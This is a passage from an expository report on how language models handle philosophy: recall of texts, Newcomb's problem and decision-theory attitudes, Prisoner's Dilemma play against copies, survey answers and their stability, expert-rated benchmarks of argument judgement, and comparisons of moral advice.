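The philosopher P. D. Magnus applies Sand's objection to philosophy in *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026), a post on his blog News For Wombats. He argues that philosophers study what Descartes actually wrote, while language models reflect their training data and aren't built to track exact wording. Philosophy written by and for these models would leave out the history of philosophy as we know it. Magnus allows that there may be a way around the problem, but calls this a guess about the future.

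### Systems that can search and quote

A partial workaround already exists. Willison (2025) stresses the difference between asking a model to recall history and giving it the original documents to work on. Sand tested recall. If a system quotes from a document it has been given, a simple program can check every quotation against the text.

Fable had missed the cause at first, but when Clifford gave it his book, it summarized his argument within minutes and raised an objection that no reviewer had made. In March 1898, five months before the water famine began, another party had won the London County Council election while promising public control of gas and water, so West Ham might simply have followed the rest of London. Clifford still thinks his argument holds, but the objection improved his interpretation. He now uses the famine to explain only how strongly West Ham felt about water.

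Search helps less when the right documents are hard to find, and no search would have found the girl's diary. On HistBench, GPT-4o scored 18.6% with ordinary web search and 28.5% with tools for archive searches, translation and reading old documents. Gao and colleagues found that retrieving documents helped less than telling a model to answer as a professional historian, which they blame on the scarcity of good material on ancient China in the collections their system searched. According to *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, an assistant that searches an archive can reach only what the archive has chosen to digitize, and it doesn't always stay close to its sources.

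Models can also misread a document they have been given. One Polish exam question gives two passages from a chronicle and asks which describes later events. Six of the eight models failed it in all three runs. Trzoss and colleagues say that the models compared what the passages described and ignored the context in which each was written. This is better evidence for the objection than Sand's test, because search can't fix this kind of mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered correctly, so the mistake isn't inevitable.

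Magnus's version of the objection is weaker than Sand's on the question of access, because the main works of Descartes and Hume are online in full and a model can quote them exactly if it looks them up. Interpretation is still difficult. To take a side on whether Descartes infers his existence from his thinking, a model has to compare the *Meditations* with his other works and his replies to critics.

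## Newcomb's problem: what a theory implies and which theory to accept

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969, raises several questions in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Arithmetic can settle some of these questions, but others have divided philosophers for more than fifty years.

### Two boxes and a predictor

A player faces two boxes. The clear one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already predicted the player's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The player knows all of this except the prediction.

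Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is inside, and taking both is strong evidence that it isn't. In dollars, the expected winnings are

$$\text{opaque box only: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

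The theory therefore recommends taking only the opaque box, or "one-boxing".

Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best outcome. By the time the player chooses, the million is either in the box or not, and nothing the player does can change that. If $p$ is the probability that it is there, the expected winnings are

$$\text{opaque box only: } p \times 1{,}000{,}000 \qquad \text{both boxes: } p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

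Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the probability is, so causal decision theory recommends "two-boxing".

The two theories would still disagree if the predictor were less accurate. With these prizes, evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, while causal decision theory recommends two-boxing even if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time.

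Nozick thought both ways of reasoning seemed valid, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise the player to take both, whatever was inside, so it would be odd to refuse just because the player can't see. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats the problem as a real test of which theory is correct, and disagrees with philosophers who dismiss it as science fiction that could never arise.

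### What a theory recommends

A philosopher who thinks causal decision theory is absurd can still work out that it implies two-boxing, just as someone can work out what follows from a theory of identity about Anna's two copies without believing the theory. What the player should do is a different question. In the 2020 survey, 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward one box, 39% accepted or leaned toward two, and 31% gave other answers, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. These figures leave out 714 of the 1,785 respondents, who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Opinion was less divided among 48 decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

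Philosophers can disagree about what a theory recommends. In the smoking lesion case, a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Its defenders reply that the smoker can already feel the craving, and that once they know about it, lighting a cigarette is no further evidence of the gene. This reply, called the tickle defence, is disputed, so a fair test of competence has to avoid such cases or state exactly what the smoker knows.

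### Capability and attitude

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) tests language models on both sides of this distinction. Its capability questions, such as what causal decision theory would recommend in a given scenario, each have one uncontroversial right answer. Its attitude questions ask about points decision theorists dispute, such as what the model would do when causal and evidential decision theory conflict. A model could answer every capability question correctly and still side with either theory.

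The models of 2024 and earlier differed a lot in their attitudes, and those that did better on the capability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. Confusion about particular scenarios doesn't seem to explain the whole trend, as it would if all the models leaned the same way but the weaker ones often misjudged which option the theory recommended. Oesterheld and colleagues compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and found that a model's overall capability still helped to predict its attitude after they allowed for how well it had understood that scenario.

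Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same trend in its newer models. Models that understood decision theory better agreed more with evidential decision theory, and letting a model do more computation before answering increased both its understanding and its agreement. In a comparison of models from many developers, the correlation between capability and rejecting the causal answers was about 0.8 overall, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

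Some of the attitude questions don't measure attitudes very well. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to act more in line with causal than with evidential decision theory, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer. But someone who rejects causal decision theory could also say no, perhaps because the programmer didn't ask for advice on decision theory. Cooper, one of the researchers behind the dataset, counts 16 such questions among those on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer, so its score probably understates its agreement with evidential decision theory.

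The scores also can't show why a model prefers one-boxing. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put forward in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and recommends the output that would have the best results. The predictor's guess depends on the player's procedure, so this theory recommends one-boxing, as evidential decision theory does. When Anthropic ran Mythos 5 at its highest effort setting, most of the model's responses mentioned functional decision theory. Since the test measures only agreement with the causal and evidential theories, a model that followed functional decision theory would be scored as agreeing with evidential decision theory on most questions.

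### Playing against a copy

Newcomb's problem is less exotic for language models than for people, because a copy of a model is a good predictor of what that model will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if the two players make the same choice with probability $b$, then on the evidential theory the expected points are

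$$\text{cooperate: } 3b \qquad \text{defect: } b + 5(1-b) = 5 - 4b$$

and cooperating is better when $b$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told the similarity, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change coming before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, even at 100%, typically on the grounds that it had no control over the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Neither theory would recommend this pattern if the percentage is the chance that both players make the same choice.

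The models that cooperated mostly cited their own payoff in their written reasoning and rarely the total for both players, so their cooperation wasn't simply altruism. But Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, which is a poor reason to cooperate. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the same relationship in terms of differences instead of similarities. A model can therefore write out something like evidential reasoning without applying it consistently.

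### Models' answers to the philosophers' survey

A small 2025 experiment, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, put the survey's 40 main questions to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2. On Newcomb's problem, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude one-boxed, while Gemini two-boxed. All five chose atheism and the view that free will is compatible with determinism. All except Grok-2 took the Humean view that laws of nature only describe regularities, which 31% of philosophers accept or lean toward.

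The one-sentence reasons reveal more than the verdicts. Gemini's reason for rejecting one-boxing was that it assumes the predictor's past predictions influence the present outcome. Those predictions do influence the outcome, because they determined what went into the box. Causal decision theorists deny only that the choice influences the prediction. Gemini's verdict is the one most decision theorists prefer, but its reason is bad, and a grader could mark it down without deciding whether one-boxing is correct.

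Some answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. GPT-4o said that personal identity depends on psychological continuity and not necessarily on a single body, then said that a teletransporter kills its passenger because the new body is a replica. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rule-based ethics that it said applied "even in trolley scenarios", then appealed to consequences to justify diverting the trolley.

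Each model answered each question once, under a single prompt that asked how it would answer "if you had opinions", so the experiment can't distinguish a stable view from a chance answer. All five models are also now old. The philosopher David Freeborn also ran the survey on a variety of models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, they often agreed with each other where philosophers disagree, even though their developers market them as ideologically different. For example, they preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat, while 48% of philosophers accept or lean toward eating meat. Freeborn hesitates to call these stances beliefs because they may be inconsistent and may change under pressure in a conversation.

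### Whether the verdicts hold

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) did repeat its questions, which were about worldviews in general. It asked eight models from six developers 42 questions, ten times each, on matters such as human nature, knowledge and the source of morality. The questions offered 119 positions in all, and on about half of them the models agreed with one another every time.

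The models' answers were less consistent when their instructions changed than when a question was repeated. Telling a model "You are a philosopher" changed few positions, although it pushed the models toward the view that reality is fundamentally spiritual. Telling it that it was a tax accountant changed more positions and made the models more favourable to hierarchical authority. Unlike a good argument, an assigned occupation is no reason to change a view about authority. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also questioned six of the models after a long, open-ended conversation between two copies of the same model. The models' answers were then more favourable to moral relativism and less favourable to mechanistic explanations of the world.

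Wording matters as well. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measured whether models gave the same answers to political surveys when the prompt changed, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two sets of yes-or-no answers match on 80% of questions, and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1.

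| Model | Prompt reworded | Model asked to answer as a language model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The newer models in the table were less stable than GPT-4o, so greater capability doesn't guarantee steadier opinions. The questions were political, and opinions about free will might be more or less stable. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that models' responses to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to the form of the prompt, and that the way researchers presented the options had distorted earlier results. Order and wording also affect professional philosophers' judgments, so this instability alone doesn't make models less reliable than people.

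Language models' answers to Newcomb's problem also seem to depend on the prompt. In one informal test, Claude Fable two-boxed by default but one-boxed when told to ignore what most philosophers think and to consider its own position. Its default answer may have been closer to a report of expert opinion than to a judgement about which boxes to take.

### What agreement among capable models would show

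The explanation for the trend toward one-boxing that is most favorable to the models is that more capable models are better at identifying the right theory. They make fewer mistakes about what each theory recommends, so they may also be better at choosing between theories. The effect of extra computation fits this explanation, since people also tend to reason better with more time.

Human expertise, however, seems to have the opposite effect. Decision theorists would presumably do very well on the capability questions, and they favour two-boxing by more than three to one. Competence can't be leading both them and the models to the truth. Defenders of the models can reply that graduate school teaches people to two-box, much as Harvard taught its students to doubt the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. But the models may also have been taught their answer in training.

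Much of the enthusiasm for functional decision theory comes from online forums about rationality and AI, where one-boxing is far more popular than it is among decision theorists. A model that learned a lot from those forums would get better at saying what each theory recommends and would also pick up the forums' preference for one-boxing, which could produce the correlation without any insight. This account fits Freeborn's finding that the models' answers tended to match clusters of belief he calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist". Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that their eight models aren't independent, since they share training data and methods, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight people who had worked separately.

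Developers' later training could also be responsible. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after Meta turned it into an assistant. On a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and alive, the original model scored within the human range, and the assistant scored significantly lower. Meta's training apparently lowered the score, though this was only one pair of models and the questions weren't about decision theory. The much tighter correlation among Anthropic's models than among OpenAI's may also reflect how Anthropic trains them.

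It isn't obvious, however, that developers' training should favour one-boxing. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning might push models toward causal decision theory, because it strengthens actions that cause high rewards. If that is right, some other influence must be pushing models more strongly toward one-boxing.

Developers could partly separate these explanations by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without the forums' discussions of decision theory, and comparing their attitudes at each stage of training. If both models came to favour one-boxing as they became more capable, the forums couldn't be the whole explanation. Decision theorists could also read the models' arguments. If a model explained what is wrong with the advice of the friend who can see into the opaque box, and decision theorists couldn't find a flaw in the explanation, they would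 have a reason to reconsider two-boxing, regardless of where the model had learned to argue that way.

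## Judging arguments: a test with expert ratings

A model's argument for one-boxing only helps readers who can tell good arguments from bad ones. If models could reliably tell the difference, people could use them to criticise philosophical work without trusting their verdicts, and developers could perhaps use them to train better philosophers. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset to test how closely models' judgements of arguments match those of human experts.

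### Rating critiques instead of verdicts

The researchers assume that arguments about a philosophical question are easier to evaluate than answers to it, especially when the evaluator knows what each argument is responding to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Bob could object that this conflicts with most people's intuitions about trolley cases, or that utilitarians struggle to compare outcomes that each contain infinite welfare. Both are sensible replies if Alice has only stated the view. But if she had already said that she only meant finite cases, the objection about infinity would be nearly irrelevant. If she had already explained why she distrusts intuitions about trolley cases, Bob would need to do more than repeat them. A reader can see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

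The dataset contains 442 positions and 951 critiques of them. Books supplied 168 of the positions, magazines, blogs and forums 108, and volunteers' philosophy coursework 41. The positions cover subjects including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Models wrote 478 of the critiques, about half. The researchers chose some of these because their best model judges disagreed about them, which makes the test harder for models than a random sample would be.

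### The rubric

Six people produced 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper, a researcher who now works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave 946 of them. Caspar Oesterheld gave 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, some ratings took more than half an hour. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

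| Dimension | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what the critic means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing? |
| Single issue | Does the critic stick to one point? |
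| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength. A product of 0.25 means the critique should reduce a convinced reader's confidence in the position by a quarter. Raters then adjust for insight, errors and bad writing, so a perfect refutation surrounded by vague, wordy text might get only 0.5.

The product of centrality and strength is more dependable than either rating alone. One position in the dataset praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without worrying about strategy. A critic imagines a voter who likes candidate A slightly more than B and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote for A alone to stop B from winning, so she has to think about strategy. Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength,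 while Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Yet their products were 0.34 and 0.32, and each gave it 0.35 overall. Raters can disagree in this way because it is often unclear whether a critic has made a strong case for something minor or a weaker case for something important.

Raters also had rules for common evasions. Someone who objects to dualism by pointing out that most philosophers reject it gets 0 for strength, because appeals to authority don't count. A critic who says a policy could have downsides, but doesn't name any, also gets 0, since the policy's supporters already know that. If a position is ambiguous, raters give more weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

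### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers since Hume have thought that nobody can validly infer what ought to be the case from premises that only describe what is the case. One position in the dataset is a supposed counterexample, which the philosopher Mark Nelson published in 1995 with characters borrowed from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
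2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look descriptive. One reports an opinion, and the other reports how accurate someone's opinions are.

A critic in the dataset objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". But the word appears only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. A journalist who reports that a dictator thinks he ought to invade his neighbour hasn't said that the dictator ought to invade. Premise 1 could be true even if Bertie ought to stay single, so the objection fails. Cooper and Oesterheld gave it 0 overall, and Nguyen gave it 0.05.

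Another critic objects to premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument has a moral premise after all. The same three raters gave this objection 0.95 or more.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the failed objection to premise 1 a score of 0.9. In its reasoning, it wrote that the premise was "grammatically descriptive", which was a reason to doubt the objection. It then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes, but of a fairly typical kind, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much reasoning. When they put solved examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures.

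The high marks for the objection to premise 2 are more debatable. If Aunt Dahlia only had opinions about racehorses, they could all be true even in a world without moral facts. A defender of the argument could therefore deny that premise 2 is a moral claim by itself. Whether this rescues the argument depends on what counts as a moral claim, which philosophers still dispute. But both sides can agree that the objection to premise 1 is bad, so raters can at least judge that objection without deciding whether anyone can get an "ought" from an "is".

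### Scoring a model's rankings

To score a model, the researchers took each pair of critiques of the same position and checked whether the model put them in the same order as Cooper did. If it didn't, they counted the difference between her two overall scores as the loss for that pair. A tie in the model's scores counted as half a mistake. The error for a position with $n$ pairs is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{pairs in the wrong order}} |h_i - h_j|$$

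where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are Cooper's scores for the two critiques in a pair. The final figure, called the weighted pairwise ranking error, is the average over all positions.

Suppose Cooper scored three critiques of a position at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model ranked the 0.5 critique above the 0.9 one but still put the 0.1 critique last. The model ordered one of the three pairs wrongly, and Cooper's scores for that pair differ by 0.4, so the error is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. If her scores for that pair had been 0.45 and 0.43, the error would have been only 0.02/3, or about 0.007. That seems fair, since such a small difference in scores may be noise.

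The researchers tested more than 40 models on 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Ranking error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | ±0.016 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | ±0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | ±0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | ±0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | ±0.019 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | ±0.024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | ±0.024 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | ±0.016 |

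Random ratings should produce about half the worst possible error, so the worst possible error is roughly 0.35. GPT-5's error was about 23% of that. This means it got about 77% of pairs right, counting pairs more when Cooper's scores were further apart. GPT-4o got about 58%, and guessing would get 50%. The intervals for the top three models overlap a lot, so their order could be due to chance.

Newer and larger models mostly did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. That is mildly reassuring, because Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please people would make the more capable models worse judges.

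Reasoning modes made little difference. The researchers compared ten models that had a reasoning mode with the same or a closely related model without one. The reasoning version did better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one, and the average improvement was about 0.001. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

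However, every model received a prompt to think step by step, so the versions without a reasoning mode also wrote out some reasoning before giving a score. The comparison was between two ways of reasoning, and didn't measure how well models judge arguments without reasoning. Cooper and colleagues still believe that longer reasoning can help.

### How far the experts agree

Whether GPT-5's error is large is hard to tell without knowing how closely another expert would match Cooper's ratings. To compare people with models, the researchers mostly used a different measure, the average gap between two sets of ratings. Half of this gap comes from the overall score and half from the other dimensions, with centrality and strength multiplied together.

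| Rater | Critiques rated by both | Rater's gap from Cooper | GPT-5's gap from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three raters were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, although the intervals for Kastner and GPT-5 overlap. They are a demanding human baseline because they worked on the project with her and knew the rubric well. A philosopher from outside the project might not have matched her as closely.

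The researchers also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some. The raters then met twice, for seven or eight hours in total, to discuss their disagreements. They were supposed to change a rating only in response to a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each rater differed from the final group average by an average of 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, the range was 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5 differed by an average of 0.169. The raters had an advantage because their own ratings went into the group average and GPT-5's didn't.

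These figures give a rough ceiling on how well a judge can be expected to score. If the final averages are correct, a perfect judge would still have a gap of about 0.126 from Cooper's first ratings, because those ratings contain some mistakes. GPT-5's gap from them was 0.206. Cooper double-checked most of her ratings before the discussion, and a perfect judge's gap from the checked ratings would be 0.079, so carelessness apparently explains a good part of the disagreement. For instance, raters often disagreed about correctness because they had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true, and they usually settled these disagreements quickly.

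The raters' first attempts had ranking errors between 0.007 and 0.024 when measured against the final averages, and GPT-5 had a ranking error of 0.068. But the interval for GPT-5 was ±0.07, so this comparison is too imprecise to be much use.

Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views about whether a critic's conclusion was true still largely agreed on the strength of the critique, as the researchers' premise predicts. Three disagreements remained large. One concerned the claim that being poor doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critic compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs just after birth. Both live under the same constraint, so the critic thinks it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall,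 Kastner and Nguyen gave it 0.70, and Oesterheld gave it 0.78.

Here the rating depends on how convincing the rater finds the comparison, and people who already think that poverty limits freedom will probably find it more convincing. Raters' verdicts can therefore influence how they rate arguments. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than different readings of the texts did, but they admit that other raters might have produced different results. Four of the six raters were co-authors of the paper. Philosophers from rival traditions might agree less, even after eight hours of discussion.

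### Ways to score well without judging well

The main results depend almost entirely on one rater, Cooper, because the ranking error compares models only with her ratings. If she tends to be too harsh on appeals to intuition, for example, a model that does the same will look like a better judge than it is. The other raters' agreement with her limits how serious this problem can be, but they rated far fewer critiques.

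Style is a bigger concern. The researchers hid the source of each critique from the raters, but it was often obvious when a model had written one. The models' critiques were disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. A judge could do fairly well by giving high scores to anything that sounded like the researchers and low scores to anything that sounded like a chatbot, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that this wouldn't be difficult. Someone could test for it by rewriting all the critiques in the same style and checking whether the models' scores as judges fell.

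Too few positions have both good and bad critiques. Many have only one critique, so there is nothing to rank, and many have only bad ones. If Cooper gave two hopeless critiques 0.02 and 0.05, we would learn very little about a model's judgement from whether it ranked them in the same order.

The ranking error also doesn't measure whether a model's scores are too high overall. A model that gave 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to the three critiques that Cooper scored at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would have a perfect ranking error, despite giving a high score to a critique she considered nearly worthless. The mean squared error does depend on the actual scores, and on that measure only a few of the best models did better than giving every critique the dataset's average of just over 0.3. The researchers don't think this measure is very informative, since a model can improve on it just by moving its ratings towards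 the middle. But the actual score still matters to a user who wants to know whether an objection works.

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar leniency in a different task. Language models proposed counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, and experts and a model judge decided which were valid. The stopped clock, for example, is a counterexample to defining knowledge as justified true belief. The model judge accepted roughly twice as many counterexamples as the experts did, although its judgements of individual counterexamples were moderately consistent with theirs. A judge like this could help someone choose the best of ten counterexamples, but it would also approve many that don't work.

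### ArgBench

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on judging arguments and other skills, using 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. In some tasks, the model has to find the premises and conclusions in a text. In others, it has to decide which side an argument supports, whether the argument contains a fallacy, or how good it is.

They scored most tasks with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when a model makes no mistakes:

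$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4.1, the best model, got these averages when the prompt included four solved examples:

| Skill | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Assessing perspective, such as which side an argument supports | 0.664 |
| Finding arguments and their parts | 0.597 |
| Reasoning about arguments, such as spotting fallacies | 0.560 |
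| Judging quality | 0.477 |

The researchers conclude that judging quality seems to be the hardest skill for language models. Larger models gained less on it than on the other skills, and changing the prompt helped only a little. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the quality scores of nine of the 11 models by 0.006 to 0.075, but slightly lowered GPT-4.1's.

The ranking of skills is somewhat uncertain. Both DeepSeek-R1 models tested did worse at reasoning about arguments than at judging their quality. The tasks also have different numbers of possible answers. One quality task has six possible grades, while several perspective tasks have only two options, so random guessing would score higher on those.

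The answers treated as correct are also less trustworthy than Cooper's ratings. According to Cooper and colleagues, two of the quality tasks use datasets of one- or two-sentence arguments scored by crowd workers. A model that disagrees with crowd workers about a single sentence hasn't necessarily judged it badly. Still, the results fit those from the expert ratings, where GPT-4.1 did better than guessing but came only 14th. Ajjour and colleagues didn't test any of the leading models of 2026.

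### Newer models

The expert-rated dataset has grown since 2025. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called LMCA, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Ratings that rose and fell exactly in step with the experts' would score 100, and random ratings would score about 0. The new scores aren't comparable with the old ranking errors. Like the old measure, the new score doesn't penalise a model for rating every critique too high by the same amount, because that doesn't change the correlation.

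LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from questions about decision theory with uncontroversial answers, and the remaining 20% measures consistency, for example whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A". On 10 August 2026 the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 out of 100 (±2.1). Even if it got full marks on the other two parts, its LMCA score must have been at least

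$$\frac{73.6 - 0.2 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100}{0.6} = 56$$

Based on how much the raters agree, the researchers estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 on LMCA. They report that the top models still score well below that. Two of the index's authors work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first, so an independent check would be useful. The dataset isn't public, but researchers can request access.

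Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the LMCA ceiling in about August 2027. Beyond that point the benchmark can't measure improvement, because it scores models on agreement with the experts. A model that identified a real flaw every rater had missed would lose marks for it. In the 2025 version, Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model judges, so she could correct some mistaken ratings, but only if she became convinced they were wrong.

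## Moral advice: quality, consistency and conduct

People who ask a language model whether to report a colleague or lend money to a brother usually judge the advice by whether it sounds right, rather than scoring it for centrality and strength as Cooper's raters did. Researchers have measured how good such advice sounds. They have also tested whether it stays the same when the question is reworded, and whether models act on the values they express.

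### The comparison with The Ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compares GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings of nuance did not differ significantly. In an interview for Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), the psychologist Maximilian Maier said the advantage was slight.

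GPT-4o may have seen some of the answers it was competing with, because its training data overlaps in time with some of the columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by testing GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style wouldn't give it away. Their raters included 17 ethics experts, who were academics and clergy. When raters scored one piece of advice at a time for usefulness, from 1 to 7, the two sources did about equally well. Other raters saw both answers and chose the more useful one without knowing who had written which:

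| Raters | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |
| All | 57% |

Only the preferences of the public and of the whole sample were statistically significant. Just 11 experts made this choice, and the confidence interval for the share of their choices favouring GPT-4 runs from roughly a third to three-quarters. The experts may well have had a clear preference that the study was too small to detect.

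Newer models score well too. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scored answers to dilemmas on 14 criteria drawn from three ethical theories. GPT-5 averaged 89 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 83 and people averaged 74. The gap between GPT-5 and people was largest on practical wisdom, where GPT-5 scored 79 and people scored 59.

### What a rating measures

Readers who rate advice as morally correct are reporting that they agree with it. Their agreement is good evidence that the advice is correct only if they can recognise correct advice, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that these readers could. He told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*) that raters who read quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. He sees no reason to trust their average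 judgement over Appiah's.

Ratings can also favour the worse adviser if they reflect anything besides correctness. Suppose readers give advice one point for being right and half a point for being warm. A columnist who is right 70% of the time but never warm would average 0.7 points, while a model that is right 60% of the time and always warm would average 1.1.

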